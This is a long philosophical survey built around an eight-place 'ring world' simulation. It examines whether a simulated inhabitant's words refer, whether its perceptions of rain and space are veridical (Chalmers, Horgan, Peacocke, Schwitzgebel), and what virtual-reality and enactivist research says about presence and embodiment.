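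The part about minds outside physical space does not apply to a simulated being, because the simulation produces the being's mind along with everything else. The ring world is unusual because the rules for the inhabitant's thinking are separate from the rules for rain and steps. Chalmers remarks that if creatures in such a simulation became scientists, they would never find the basis of their thinking in the world around them, so they would become dualists, and in a way they would be correct.

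Chalmers offers two principles in reply to the obvious objection that a simulation of physical processes isn't the real thing. First, any computation that could simulate physical space and time could also turn out to underlie real physics. Second, if a computation could underlie real physics, it doesn't matter what implements it or whether anyone meant it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must also have the right causal connection to somebody's experiences, and that it is just a simulation if nobody is connected to it.

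The first principle concerns simulations that include every particle, whereas the ring world represents rain with one bit per place. Chalmers compares simulations without microscopic detail to a world in which large objects are fundamental and have no smaller parts. On this comparison, the ring world would have real rain but no raindrops. An inhabitant's chemical theories about the rain would be false, but the inhabitant could still be right that it was raining at place 3.

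The second principle is more controversial. Someone who thinks that real rain has to be in real space will reject it, because the cells for places 3 and 4 may be at opposite ends of the chip. Chalmers calls space the biggest worry for his view, and replies that what spatial words refer to also depends on the speaker's surroundings. His student Brad Thompson imagined a Doubled Earth where "one metre" refers to what we call two metres. In the ring world, "next to" would refer to whatever relation makes one place seem next to another, and that relation comes from the rule for taking steps. Doubled Earth is limited evidence for this, since everything there is still in space. Chalmers gets more support from physicists who take seriously the idea that space emerges from something that isn't spatial.

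If the argument works, the inhabitant's word "rain" refers to rain made of bits. Our word does not, unless we are also in a simulation. The inhabitant can therefore truly say "Rain is made of bits" while we truly say "There is no rain in that machine", because the two words sound alike but refer to different things. Chalmers presents these claims about reference as consequences of his argument, so he doesn't need a causal theory to determine what the word refers to. He also doesn't identify a virtual object with any exact set of bits. He compares it to a chair, which exists even though no precise part of the quantum wave function, physicists' basic description of matter, is the chair. On this view, the rain can survive a move to another part of the computer's memory.

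Beisbart, in *Virtual Realism*, complains that Chalmers never really specifies what virtual objects are, and that his view therefore comes close to treating them as fictions. Chalmers replied in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020) by clarifying what he means by digital objects and data structures. According to *The Virtual as Personal*, Chalmers takes virtual entities to depend on physical data structures, such as patterns of voltages in a computer's circuits. Some cases remain unclear, such as whether a live backup of the rain numbers, kept in a second set of the host computer's cells, would be part of the rain.

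In *Chalmers on virtual reality*, Koch argues that the things a headset wearer encounters are fictional, but he grants for the sake of argument that things in a permanent simulation are real. A headset wearer can compare virtual rain with the rain outside, while a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation has only known simulated rain.

### Hanley on kind terms

Hanley accepts that there are virtual objects, but he raises an objection about kind terms, which are words for everything of a certain kind, such as "brain" or "city". Chalmers thinks that some words mean the same inside a simulation as outside, and he calls these words semantically neutral. His examples include "friend", "philosopher", "action" and "envatted", which he applies to any mind that gets its inputs from a matrix and sends its outputs to it. So a simulated being that thinks it has friends means what we mean, and it is right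 if it has friends in its own environment.

Hanley suggests that neutral words name functional kinds. What someone does makes her a philosopher, whether or not she is made of bits, whereas water must have the right chemical structure. But he thinks "desert" and "city" are arguably as neutral as "friend", and this causes trouble because a kind term also applies to things the speaker has no causal link to. "Tucson" refers to one city through a chain of speakers, whereas "city" applies to cities everywhere.

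Suppose a brain that has always been in a vat in Tucson thinks "I am not in a desert city." The thought seems true because the brain lives by the sea in its simulation, but it also seems false because the vat is in a desert city. Hanley calls this predicament *semantic strangeness*. The word "lamp" could cause the same trouble in the ring world, since a lamp is roughly anything whose function is to give light. If the inhabitant stands at place 7 and thinks "There is no lamp above me" while the host computer sits under an engineer's desk lamp, it isn't obvious whether the desk lamp makes the thought false.

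Nobody seems to have published a reply to Hanley, but some of Chalmers's earlier arguments could be used against him. Chalmers argues that a person isn't necessarily in a dark room just because their brain is. If Descartes was right that minds are outside space, someone could still be out in the sun. For Chalmers, where someone is depends on what their mind is connected to through perception and action. If he is also right about spatial words, "above me" refers to a relation between things in the ring world. The desk lamp doesn't stand in that relation to the inhabitant, so the thought is true even if the desk lamp counts as a lamp. The same reply works for "in a desert city".

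It doesn't work for "envatted", which isn't about location. Hanley imagines being envatted and believing that he isn't. The belief seems true in the simulated world and false in the world outside. Chalmers could answer that it is simply false, because the believer gets his inputs from a simulation. That answer is consistent with his view, since he claims only that *most* of such a being's ordinary beliefs are true.

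Hanley considers another way out, *global structuralism*, on which even functional kinds require the basic material of the speaker's own world. A lamp made of bits would not be a lamp in our sense, and the inhabitant's word "lamp" would not apply to the engineer's desk lamp. But the host computer might itself be inside a larger simulation. The desk lamp would then be made of bits too, and the inhabitant's word would apply to it. Hanley worries that we can't tell whether we are outside any simulation, connected to one without being made of bits, or made of bits and connected to a simulation within a larger one. In the last case, semantic strangeness returns. Nesting also creates what Chalmers calls a "smallish hole" in Putnam's argument. If a brain in a vat were itself part of a simulation, it might be of the same kind as the virtual brains it perceives, and its word "brain" could then refer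 to real brains in vats.

Hanley mainly attacks the claim that Chalmers has answered scepticism, and he allows that Chalmers may be right about words like "water" and "hair". So his argument is compatible with the inhabitant's word "rain" referring to rain made of bits. But it is not clear that "rain" works like "water". If rain is whatever comes down from above and makes things wet, then simulated rain might be rain in our sense too. In *Structuralism as a response to skepticism* (2018), Chalmers understands physical entities as those that play a certain structural role, which makes this reading more natural. He also notes that his argument would still work if virtual tables were simply tables, although he suspects this is implausible.

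### Words and experiences

An internalist can accept that causal links determine what a word refers to and still deny that they determine the content of an experience. Suppose a copy of the inhabitant's part of the program controls a small cart that moves between eight real gardens, where rain gauges supply the rain numbers. If it rains only in the third garden, W switches on and off exactly as it does in the ring world, and the copy thinks "It's raining." By Putnam's standards, the copy's word refers to water from the clouds, while the inhabitant's word refers at most to something in the host computer. But if both are conscious and all their inner states match, the rain presumably feels the same to both.

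Chalmers describes what the two speakers share by giving each sentence two sets of truth conditions. A sentence's *secondary intension* is the set of possible worlds where it is true when each word keeps its actual referent. For the copy in the gardens, "It's raining" is then true in worlds where water is falling, and for the inhabitant, in worlds where there is rain made of bits. The *primary intension* is the set of worlds where the sentence is true when we treat each world as the speaker's actual world. This set is the same for both speakers, since it contains every world with a shower of stuff that looks and feels like rain. A word's primary intension resembles Fodor's narrow content, since it gives a referent only when combined with a particular world.

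So an internalist can agree with Chalmers that "rain" refers to something made of bits, and disagree with externalists only about whether the referent is part of what the experience presents. Putnam's argument can't settle this, because it concerns the relation between words and things, and a difference in what two words refer to need not affect how things look or feel. Whether the inhabitant's experience is accurate depends largely on how demanding the shared content is. If the experience presents only the usual cause of sensations like these, the rain variable fits. But if it presents something as having the very coldness and wetness that the inhabitant feels, there may be nothing in the host computer that fits, and the inhabitant could then refer to the rain while experiencing it wrongly.

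## Would its perceptions be true or a lasting illusion?

Suppose the inhabitant's part of the program fully simulates a human brain, and standing at place 3 feels to the inhabitant the way standing in a wet street near a lamp feels to us. The host computer contains no street. Some philosophers conclude the inhabitant would be wrong about its surroundings for its whole life, whatever its words refer to. Others think it would see its world about as accurately as we see ours.

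### Content from feeling alone

The case for a lasting illusion usually starts from the view that how an experience feels is enough to give it content. Horgan and Tienson (2002) call this *phenomenal intentionality* ("intentionality" is philosophers' word for aboutness). Two creatures are *phenomenal duplicates* if their experiences feel exactly alike throughout their lives. Horgan and Tienson claim that phenomenal duplicates share much of the content of their experiences and thoughts, whatever their surroundings. Under this definition, duplicates need not be made of the same material, so a conscious simulated being could be a phenomenal duplicate of one of us.

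Horgan and Tienson use the example of seeing a picture that hangs crooked. The experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of the viewer and it is crooked. The viewer's duplicate in a vat has an experience that feels the same, and it can seem to itself to fetch a level, check the frame, and discover that the picture is straight and the wall uneven. The same checks would count for or against both experiences. Horgan and Tienson take this as strong evidence that the two experiences are accurate under the same conditions, though they don't define content by such checks.

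Horgan and Tienson also accept that reference needs a suitable relation to the thing referred to. If Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns and each says "That's an old barn", the truth of each remark depends on a different building. But both remarks require that the speaker is looking at a real barn, not a stage front, and that it is old. They think the feel of an experience determines this shared requirement, and so determines what *could* count as the barn or the cat that someone is thinking about. Only then can causal links connect the thought to a particular barn or to a kind of animal. A deluded duplicate that has never encountered anything that meets the requirement for cats has thoughts directed at cats, but they refer to nothing. Brian Loar draws a similar distinction in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, saying that an isolated brain's perceptions purport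 to refer, as ours do, whether or not they succeed.

To show that a brain in a vat could share our contents, Horgan and Tienson add that feeling depends only on what happens inside the brain. They argue that outside things affect experience only by stimulating the sense organs, which send impulses inward, and that the same impulses from another source would produce the same experience. But someone who thinks that experiences are like mosquito bites, which are partly defined by their cause, could accept that a chain of causes runs from a tree to the brain and still hold that the tree is part of what makes the experience the one it is. Pautz describes theories of this sort in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*. They hold that colours and sounds are physical properties outside the head, and that we are conscious of them only if our senses track them.

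Ned Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment is a problem for these theories. Grass there is red, but everyone wears colour-inverting lenses from birth, so looking at grass puts them in the brain state that green grass produces in us. Suppose someone from Earth moves there, gets the lenses, and stays for decades. Chalmers points out in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience* that what her experience represents might gradually shift from green to red and be divided between them for a time. But it is hard to make sense of an experience whose *feel* is divided in this way. If that's right, we have some reason to think the feel doesn't depend on the colour outside.

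The claim that feeling determines content has critics too. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that it requires feelings and contents to vary together in a way that Horgan, Tienson and their colleague George Graham haven't established. Bailey and Richards's strongest doubts are about states other than perceptions, so these doubts matter less here.

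Horgan and Tienson's argument doesn't show that the inhabitant is deluded, even if we accept all of it. For the shared content to be true, there must be a picture that hangs crooked, or a lamp one step ahead. A lamp made of bits, one step away by the program's rules, might meet that requirement. Horgan and Tienson describe the experience of a brain in a vat as radically illusory, which is correct only if the way things look requires a kind of space that the host computer doesn't provide.

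### Space as whatever plays a role

Chalmers approaches the question through colour. He says the most common view of Inverted Earth is that nobody is under an illusion, there or here. On this view, an experience that feels greenish represents whatever colour normally causes it, which is green for us and red for the people with the lenses, so both groups see grass correctly.

He thinks the same goes for left and right, for size, and even for shape, where disagreeing is most tempting. Suppose a duplicate of Earth travels past us at 0.87 times the speed of light. Under special relativity, lengths along the direction of travel shrink by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), about one half at that speed. Albert, on our Earth, looks at a square tile. His twin looks at a tile that he calls square, but by our measurements it is twice as long one way as the other. By the twin's measurements, Albert's tile has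 those proportions. Relativity gives neither planet a privileged point of view, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them sees his tile correctly. If both do, and their experiences feel the same, the feel alone doesn't determine which shape an experience represents.

An opponent can reply that both tiles are square when measured by someone at rest beside them, and that a squarish experience presents this at-rest shape. Chalmers answers that seeing a speeding tile as oblong would then be an illusion, contrary to the usual understanding of relativity. This answer is weaker than the argument from symmetry, since nobody has ever seen a tile move that fast.

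The resulting view is *spatial functionalism*, on which space is whatever plays the space role. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, gives the role three parts:

- Motion: things change their location continuously over time.
- Interaction: things that are close together affect each other more than things that are far apart.
- Perception: something at a certain distance tends to cause an experience as of something at that distance.

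So far the inhabitant of the ring world has noticed the lamp only when standing at place 4, so let us give it a light sensor. The number of steps between places i and j, going the shorter way round, is

d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, 8 − |i − j|).

Places 3 and 4 are one step apart, and so are places 8 and 1. No two places are more than four steps apart. At each tick, the sensor receives a brightness of 4 − d, where d is the number of steps to the lamp. The simulated brain turns a brightness of 3 into an experience of a lamp one step away, a brightness of 2 into an experience of a lamp two steps away, and so on.

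Step distance now plays all three roles. The inhabitant never moves more than one step per tick, which is as close to continuous motion as a world with eight places can get. The lamp affects it more strongly when fewer steps separate them, and a lamp two steps away normally causes an experience of a lamp two steps away. Distance on the chip plays none of these roles, since moving the cells around wouldn't change how the inhabitant moves or what it sees. So if distance is whatever plays these roles, the lamp really is one step from place 3, and the inhabitant sees it where it is.

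A lifelong experience can still be false. If permanent fog at place 6 cuts the brightness there by one, the lamp always looks three steps away when seen from that spot, although it is only two. Chalmers allows for lasting errors of this kind, as long as we match spatial experiences to spatial relations as a whole system and not one at a time. He also allows for a creature whose experiences come from random signals and are orderly only by luck. Its experiences have no normal cause, so there is nothing for them to represent correctly.

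The ring world's small size causes a further problem. A simulated human brain might experience what seems to be a smooth street with width and height, but the ring has only eight places along one dimension, with nothing halfway between places 3 and 4. If the inhabitant seems to see a puddle at the halfway point, nothing in the ring plays the role of that point, so the experience is wrong by Chalmers's own standard. He concedes that a matrix might distort continuity, betweenness or the number of dimensions, and that his examples may not carry over to it. A simulation that tracked every particle would be much less prone to this problem.

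### Edenic, Fregean and Russellian content

Many people will still feel that the inhabitant is deceived, since there is no lamp out there in front of it. Chalmers distinguishes three layers of the experience's content, and he thinks these people are right about one of them. The layers are easiest to see in the case of colour.

When we look at a ripe apple, redness seems to be a simple quality spread over its skin. Chalmers calls this the experience's *Edenic* content, because apples might have had such a quality in the Garden of Eden. Science has found that surfaces reflect some wavelengths more than others, but it has found no such simple quality. The *Fregean* content, named after Gottlob Frege, is that the apple has whatever property normally causes experiences like this one. The *Russellian* content, named after Bertrand Russell, is that the apple has that specific property, in this case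 a certain way of reflecting light. The Edenic content is false and the other two are true. Chalmers says that the experience is *imperfectly* veridical, and that this is all we ordinarily mean by seeing an apple's colour correctly. In *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World*, he calls the general position imperfect realism. On this view, colours exist, and although they aren't exactly what they seem, they are close enough to deserve the name.

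Suppose the inhabitant stands at place 3 and sees the lamp one step ahead. The Edenic content of its experience places the lamp in a single container that holds everything, obeys Euclid's geometry, and is the same for all observers. Nothing in the host computer matches that. The Fregean content is that the lamp stands in whatever relation to the inhabitant normally causes experiences like this, which is true. The Russellian content concerns the relation itself, which is one application of the rule for taking steps. If the cart that moves among real gardens had an experience that felt the same, the Edenic and Fregean contents would be the same, but the Russellian content would concern ordinary distance. We can treat the coldness of the rain in the same way. Nothing in the machine has that quality, but the rain variable regularly causes the inhabitant to experience it.

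Chalmers thinks that we are in a similar position. Physics describes a space that is curved, that different observers separate from time in different ways, and that may depend on something more basic. If so, the Edenic content of our own spatial experience is also false, but ordinary spatial claims, such as that basketball players are over six feet tall, are still true. The inhabitant would therefore be under an illusion only in the sense that we all are.

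### Horgan's reply

Horgan has since argued against this in a symposium on *Reality+* in *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Mind*. According to Chalmers, Horgan accepts something like the layered view for colour. On that view, colour experiences always misrepresent, but the judgement that an apple is red can be true because it concerns a physical property. Horgan rejects the same account of space. He holds that we are directly acquainted with spatial relations, that our perceptions and judgements are both about them, and that the world around us has them. A brain in a vat is acquainted with the same relations and attributes them in the same pattern, but to surroundings that lack them.

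Horgan therefore has to defend the premise that our world contains the kind of space that experience presents. Without it, he can't distinguish our situation from the inhabitant's, and any defense of our perceptions may apply to the inhabitant's too. He might argue that the way things look doesn't commit us to Euclidean geometry or to space being fundamental. Chalmers grants that this could perhaps be defended, but he can't see how the space we experience could turn out to be relative to an observer. Brian Cutter gives Horgan some support on this point, arguing in *Spatial Experience and Special Relativity* (2017) that relativity doesn't prevent objects from having Edenic shapes. Even if Cutter is right, physicists might discover that space depends on something non-spatial, and Horgan would then have to show that experience is neutral about whether it does.

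Horgan's own view of experience adds to the difficulty. He thinks the feel of an experience doesn't depend on the surroundings, so he must allow that we could be acquainted with spatial relations that nothing around us stands in. Our physical theories about space would then be false, even if their mathematics was right and they predicted every observation. Chalmers prefers to say that the theories would still be true, and many physicists would probably agree.

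Even if we discovered that our world has no Edenic space, Horgan wouldn't let just anything that plays the role of space count as space. One of his proposed "reference-eligibility constraints" is that the properties must belong to objects we perceive, and he thinks nobody in a simulation perceives genuine objects. Chalmers answers that people in a simulation perceive digital objects, and that he has argued for this at length. The constraint can't decide the matter by itself, because applying it requires knowing whether the lamp in the ring world is a genuine object, which is a large part of what the two disagree about.

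### Circularity and the world of pitch

Chalmers has to defend the claim that whatever plays the space role is space in the ordinary sense. Christopher Peacocke attacks this claim in the same symposium, asking whether we can describe the role without mentioning space. In his view, the conditions on motion and interaction are too weak to single out space, so the condition on perception has to do so. But that condition mentions spatial experience, and Peacocke thinks we can only explain what makes an experience spatial by referring to space. Defining space as whatever causes experiences as of space therefore seems circular.

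Chalmers breaks the circle by using two notions of space. An experience is spatial because it presents Edenic space, whether or not anything like Edenic space exists. The experience then helps us find space in the ordinary, non-Edenic sense. Someone who rejects Edenic properties can't use this answer, so Chalmers offers another. We can recognise spatial experiences by how they feel before we have any theory of what space is, and then look for their causes. For example, the inhabitant can notice that the lamp looks further away from place 7 than from place 5 without knowing what distance is. The description of the role would still mention space, so it couldn't fully define space in other terms, but we could use it to work out which relation in the host computer to count as distance.

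Peacocke describes a flat world full of sounds to show that playing the right role in motion and interaction isn't enough to make something a spatial dimension. A sound affects another only if they are close in pitch, and sounds can move up and down in pitch as well as across the plane. Pitch behaves like a third spatial dimension in these respects, but a high note still isn't literally above a low one.

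Chalmers first points out that his view only tells us what to say about our own world, depending on how it turns out. Similarly, we can discover that the stuff in our lakes is H2O without supposing that whatever fills lakes on another planet is water. So he asks us to imagine learning that *our* world has only two ordinary dimensions, and that pitch has always played the role of the third, including causing all our experiences of where things are along it. He thinks we would say that we had discovered what the third dimension is made of, not that there had never been one. He finds the case less clear if pitch played no part in our spatial experience.

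This answer is good enough for the dispute about simulations. A lifelong inhabitant with a light sensor is in the situation that Chalmers finds clear, because step distance causes its experiences of distance. Before we added the sensor, it had no experience of anything at a distance, and it was about as doubtful that step distance was real distance as that pitch was. Peacocke's example is a greater threat to a different project that interests Chalmers, describing the space role without mentioning experience. Physicists who try to derive space from something non-spatial would prefer such a description, since they don't want consciousness to have a special place in their theory.

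### Newman's objection

A role defined by structure alone would be far too easy to fill, because any large enough collection of things could fill it. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of its relations and not what those relations are. Russell conceded the point. In mathematics, a relation between two things is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can define a relation that arranges any eight coins in a circle by listing pairs that link each coin to the next. The statement "some relation arranges eight things in a circle" is therefore true of the coins and of any other eight things, and all we learn from it is that the world contains at least eight things.

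If the space role were like this, the inhabitant's perceptions would be true, but only because almost no perception could be false. Experiencing the lamp as one step away would be correct on one list of pairs, and experiencing it as three steps away would be correct on another. The rock on the window sill ran the ring world by a similar trick.

Structuralists reply by limiting which relations count. Chalmers requires the right *causal* pattern, so a relation between places must make a difference to where things can go and what affects what. Listing coin 3 beside coin 4 doesn't change how anything moves. The relation must also help to cause the right experiences, and no arrangement of the coins causes the inhabitant to see a lamp. These limits rule out the thousands of arbitrary circles but allow step distance.

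But the words "cause" and "experience" must then mean something definite. If a cause were merely whatever plays the causal role in some pattern, Newman could find another list of pairs to play it. In *Three Puzzles*, Chalmers says that "conscious", "law of nature" and possibly words for causation, like "zero", keep the same reference whatever the speaker's surroundings. So his view isn't purely structural, because it requires us to grasp experience, and causes or laws, in some way other than by describing their roles. The defence is weaker for causation, which he includes only tentatively. Still, Horgan also relies on our direct grasp of experience, and he needs a direct grasp of space as well.

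### How little it could know

Even if the inhabitant's perceptions are true, it can learn very little from them about what underlies its world. Schwitzgebel (2017) illustrates this in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk* with an immaterial computer. He begins with the Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules and can carry out any computation, given enough time and tape. Then he imagines Angel, a soul with a perfect memory but no size or location. Angel remembers a musical note for each whole number, and moves to the next or previous number where the machine would move along its tape. Its moods, from sad to happy, serve as the machine's internal states.

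If it doesn't matter what a computer is made of, Angel could run the ring world, using a certain note at a certain number to represent the rain at place 3. The inhabitant would feel the rain and see the lamp one step ahead, although the system running its world had no spatial properties. Anyone who doubts this substrate independence will deny that Angel's thoughts could produce an experience like ours. Schwitzgebel only wants to show how Immanuel Kant *might* be right that space belongs to the way things appear to us and not to things as they are in themselves.

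A spatial functionalist will say that Angel has spatial properties, since something in its memory plays the space role. Schwitzgebel has an answer to one version of this view. Perhaps being sweet partly consists in tending to taste sweet to creatures like us. If being spatial likewise partly consists in producing spatial experiences, then nothing is spatial independently of minds, much as Kant thought. This answer doesn't apply to Chalmers's version, which Schwitzgebel explicitly sets aside, because Chalmers uses experience only to identify a relation that could exist without anyone to experience it.

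Schwitzgebel's other answer is more troubling for Chalmers, because he questions whether a simulation would contain a large and stable world to play the role. Big simulations may be expensive, and the designers may want only a short experiment or a toy. They might run a simulation for two hours, or include only one person in a room. A person in such a simulation would remember a childhood that never happened and believe in continents that don't exist. Those beliefs would be false even if functionalism is right, because nothing in the computer plays the role of the missing years and places. If we are in a simulation, Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to be confident that it is both large and lasting.

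The inhabitant couldn't even be sure how big its ring is. If it walks forward from the rain, it meets rain again after eight steps. The same would happen in a ring of sixteen places with rain at places 3 and 11 and lamps at places 4 and 12, provided that the sensor responds only to the nearest lamp. The inhabitant can't leave a mark on anything, so it could never find out by walking which ring it was in. In the larger ring, each lamp would be as far away as it looked. But whenever the inhabitant walked eight steps from one lamp to the other and thought "Here is that lamp again", it would be wrong, and it could keep making that mistake for the rest of its life.

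## What would make it feel present in that world?

Someone watching a film of a wet street can see that it is raining and that a lamp stands beyond the puddles. Her experience has content, which may be accurate, but she doesn't feel that the rain could reach her. The same could be true of the inhabitant. Suppose that at every tick we gave it the rain and lamp numbers for all eight places, wherever it stood. It might then have accurate experiences about the whole ring, but they would be the same at place 3 as at place 7, so nothing in them would indicate where the inhabitant was.

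What would be missing is presence, which researchers study in people who wear headsets or stand in rooms with projected walls.

### Place and plausibility

Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, divides presence into two illusions. *Place illusion* is the illusion of being in the place the system displays. *Plausibility illusion* is the illusion that the events there are really happening. In both cases, the person knows that the illusion is false.

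Place illusion depends on *sensorimotor contingencies*, the rules by which what we sense changes as we move. For example, the view shifts when we turn our heads, and we can see under a table when we bend down. A headset that tracks head movement can change the view in the same way. *A Separate Reality* (2022), an update of Slater's paper, argues that a desktop screen can't produce this illusion, because anyone who looks away from it sees their own room. A novel can't produce it either. People who read about a fire in a railway station stay in their chairs, but participants in a virtual station tended to follow the crowd when it ran.

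To be plausible, a scene should respond to what the participant does, and some events should be directed at her without prompting, as when a virtual stranger smiles at her. If the scene copies real life, it should also fit what she knows about real life. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes an experiment with a virtual string quartet, which participants found more plausible when the players occasionally glanced at them.

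One of the two illusions can occur without the other. In a video call, we have no doubt that the conversation is happening, but we don't feel that we are in the other person's kitchen. *A Separate Reality* reports an experiment that tried to separate the illusions without asking for ratings. Participants first tried a virtual scene at its best. They then started again with a poor version and improved the lighting, the field of view, the display or their virtual body, one step at a time, until the original feeling came back. Those trying to recover the sense of being there chose different improvements from those trying to recover the sense that events were real. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, which may itself give people the idea of "being there". Slater once asked people how "colourful" their previous day had been, a concept he had made up, and their answers still correlated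 with their other answers.

In the ring world, the inhabitant's input follows simple sensorimotor rules. When it steps from place 2 to place 3, the brightness at its light sensor rises from 2 to 3 and W switches on, and a step back reverses both changes. Plausibility seems harder to achieve, since the rain never responds to the inhabitant and nothing there greets it. But what counts as plausible also depends on what someone is used to. Brubach and colleagues had 40 people handle virtual cubes that either fell normally or floated, and told half of the people to expect weightlessness. The explanation made no significant difference to how plausible they found the cubes, and 39 of the 40 chose the falling cubes as more plausible. *A Separate Reality* objects that the questionnaire measured whether the cubes met expectations, not whether their movements seemed to be really happening. Either way,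 the participants had spent their lives among objects that fall, whereas an inhabitant that has only known rain at place 3 has no other weather to compare it with.

### A body to be there with

Presence also seems to involve a body. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, and the participant usually starts to feel that the rubber hand is their own. Slater, Spanlang and colleagues (2010), in *First person experience of body transfer in virtual reality*, tried something similar with a whole body, using male participants and a life-sized virtual woman. Across eight conditions, the experiment independently varied whether a man saw the scene through the woman's eyes or from outside her body, whether her reflection in a virtual mirror moved in time with him, and whether the touches he saw on her body matched touches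 he felt on his own.

Seeing through her eyes was enough to make the men feel that the virtual body was theirs, although earlier work had treated matching touch as the crucial factor. The evidence came from questionnaires and from heart rates, which slowed when something threatened the body. A man's heart might also slow because he sees a threat to somebody else, but then it should also slow when he watches from outside her body. Comparing the two viewpoints is therefore more informative than looking at heart rates alone.

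Feeling that a body is one's own, or ownership, is different from feeling in control of it. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), one group had a virtual body that kept still. A second group, of 35 adults, spent five minutes in front of a virtual mirror with a body that copied their movements. The researchers concluded that a responsive body supports the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. According to *Impact of virtual reality on sensory neuroscience* (2025), changing how a virtual body looks can affect ownership alone, while changing how well people control it can affect agency alone. *Effect of unilaterally manipulating the step length of an embodied avatar* (2026) adds a third component, self-location, the feeling of being inside the virtual body. Of the three, self-location is closest to what the inhabitant needs to feel that it is at place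 3.

*Presence Is Reality* (Singleton and Fotopoulou, 2026) argues that presence in a headset and the ordinary sense that the world is real come from the same mechanisms. It draws on theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input, including signals from the heart and other organs, and presence weakens when the predictions fail. Mismatches between sight and touch reduce presence in virtual reality. Outside virtual reality, they can make people feel that their bodies aren't their own, which resembles a symptom of depersonalization-derealization disorder, in which people's bodies or surroundings seem unreal. In one experiment, healthy volunteers who did tasks in virtual reality while looking down at themselves from outside their bodies reported a large increase in such feelings.

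If Singleton and Fotopoulou are right, presence isn't specific to headsets, and a simulated being whose predictions usually succeeded might feel as present in its world as we do in ours. They also cite Antti Revonsuo, who argued that presence is the same in dreams, virtual reality and waking life. A dreamer feels she is in one place while her body lies still in another. But Singleton and Fotopoulou acknowledge that similar findings and overlapping brain regions don't prove a common mechanism, and they call for experiments that compare the two directly.

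Participants in all of these experiments keep their real bodies, with a heartbeat and a sense of which way is down. The men in Slater and colleagues' experiment felt that they had exchanged one body for another, but each had already learned what it is like to have a body. So the experiment doesn't show whether a virtual body could give a sense of self to a creature that had never had any other. The participants were also conscious throughout, so the results bear on what makes conscious people feel present, not on what makes anything conscious.

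Finally, the participants know that they are in a laboratory. Singleton and Fotopoulou report that people playing horror games in virtual reality calm themselves by remembering that it is only virtual. A lifelong inhabitant of the ring world can't do this. It also may not be under an illusion, because the headset wearer's sense of place is illusory only in that her body is somewhere else, and a simulated being has no body elsewhere. If Chalmers is right that step distance is real distance in the ring world, its feeling that it is one step from the lamp would be correct.

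### The vat that turns into a body

In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli argue that nobody could build a brain in a vat, meaning a brain without a body. They defend the *enactive* view of experience, which holds that consciousness is a process by which a living body regulates itself while interacting with its surroundings. Their opponents hold that the brain alone directly determines what we experience, and that the body matters only because it affects the brain.

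Their argument begins with keeping the brain alive. Neurons need more blood as soon as they become active, so the vat needs something like blood vessels that respond to local demand. It also needs a pump, a supply of oxygen and glucose, and a way to remove waste. The brain's needs change from moment to moment with activity it generates itself, so an outside controller couldn't just follow a schedule. The vat has to respond to the brain, and the brain has to keep the vat's workings within the range the brain needs, just as a brain and body regulate each other.

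The brain also needs input. If we connected it to the ring world, its nerve signals would have to change in step with every movement it tried to make. Each signal would disturb the chemical balance that the vat maintains, so the stimulating equipment would have to work as part of the life support. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain must control this equipment itself, through loops that run from movement to sensation and back. The "vat" would then be a self-sustaining system that controls its own sensing and moving. They count any such system as a body, whatever its material, so the brain would have a substitute body.

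Ned Block objects that the enactive view confuses what causes an experience with what constitutes it. He thinks that if the right brain state came about by chance in a brain without a body, the experience would still occur. Jesse Prinz adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience the way some neurons' activity does, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost.

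Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such findings concern differences between one experience and another, such as seeing a face and seeing a house. The people in these experiments are already awake and aware, so the findings don't explain why they are conscious at all. Thompson and Cosmelli think this background consciousness depends partly on structures deep in the brain that help regulate the body and are closely connected with it. They compare Block's floating brain to a stomach outside the body, which wouldn't be digesting anything even if it went through all the same internal states.

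The reply to Prinz is good, but the comparison with the stomach assumes that experience, like digestion, requires something outside the organ, which Block denies. The argument about the vat doesn't settle the matter either. Showing that a brain can't work without a body, or a substitute for one, doesn't establish whether experience requires a body in the way a mosquito bite requires a mosquito, or whether the body only causes experience, as radiation causes cancer. Thompson and Cosmelli accept that even if we can never separate the brain from the body, experience might depend on brain states alone. But they claim that, in that case, neuroscientists still shouldn't try to explain consciousness by the brain alone.

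### Could the body be simulated too?

Thompson and Cosmelli say that the brain's equipment for sensing and moving must be "synthetic, not virtual". This would be a problem for a living brain connected to the ring world, because the pump keeping it alive would be in our world, while the brain would see the lamp from a position in the ring.

A functionalist, who thinks that what matters about a mind or a body is how it is organized, can use Thompson and Cosmelli's definition of a body against them. If a body is any self-sustaining system that controls its own sensing and moving, its heart and blood vessels could be simulated along with the brain. A living brain needs a real pump because computed blood carries no oxygen to real neurons, but simulated neurons need only simulated oxygen. Thompson and Cosmelli also argue, following Daniel Dennett, that no computer could work out the right input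 for every possible movement in time. That is a serious practical obstacle for a living brain, which keeps running while the computer calculates. If the brain is simulated too, the whole simulation can be paused until the calculation is finished.

An enactivist can answer that a simulated body doesn't really sustain itself. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* quotes a definition of an autonomous system as one whose processes generate and sustain its identity "under precarious circumstances". The basic example is a living cell, which keeps producing the parts that produce it. According to *Irruption Theory*, an organism has to maintain its form while its matter is continuously replaced, and it always faces the possibility of death. On this view, an organism has a stake in what happens because it would cease to exist if it stopped maintaining itself. The inhabitant's simulated heart doesn't maintain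 any of the computer memory that stores its body. If the heart stopped, the computer would store the numbers for the dead body as reliably as it had for the living one.

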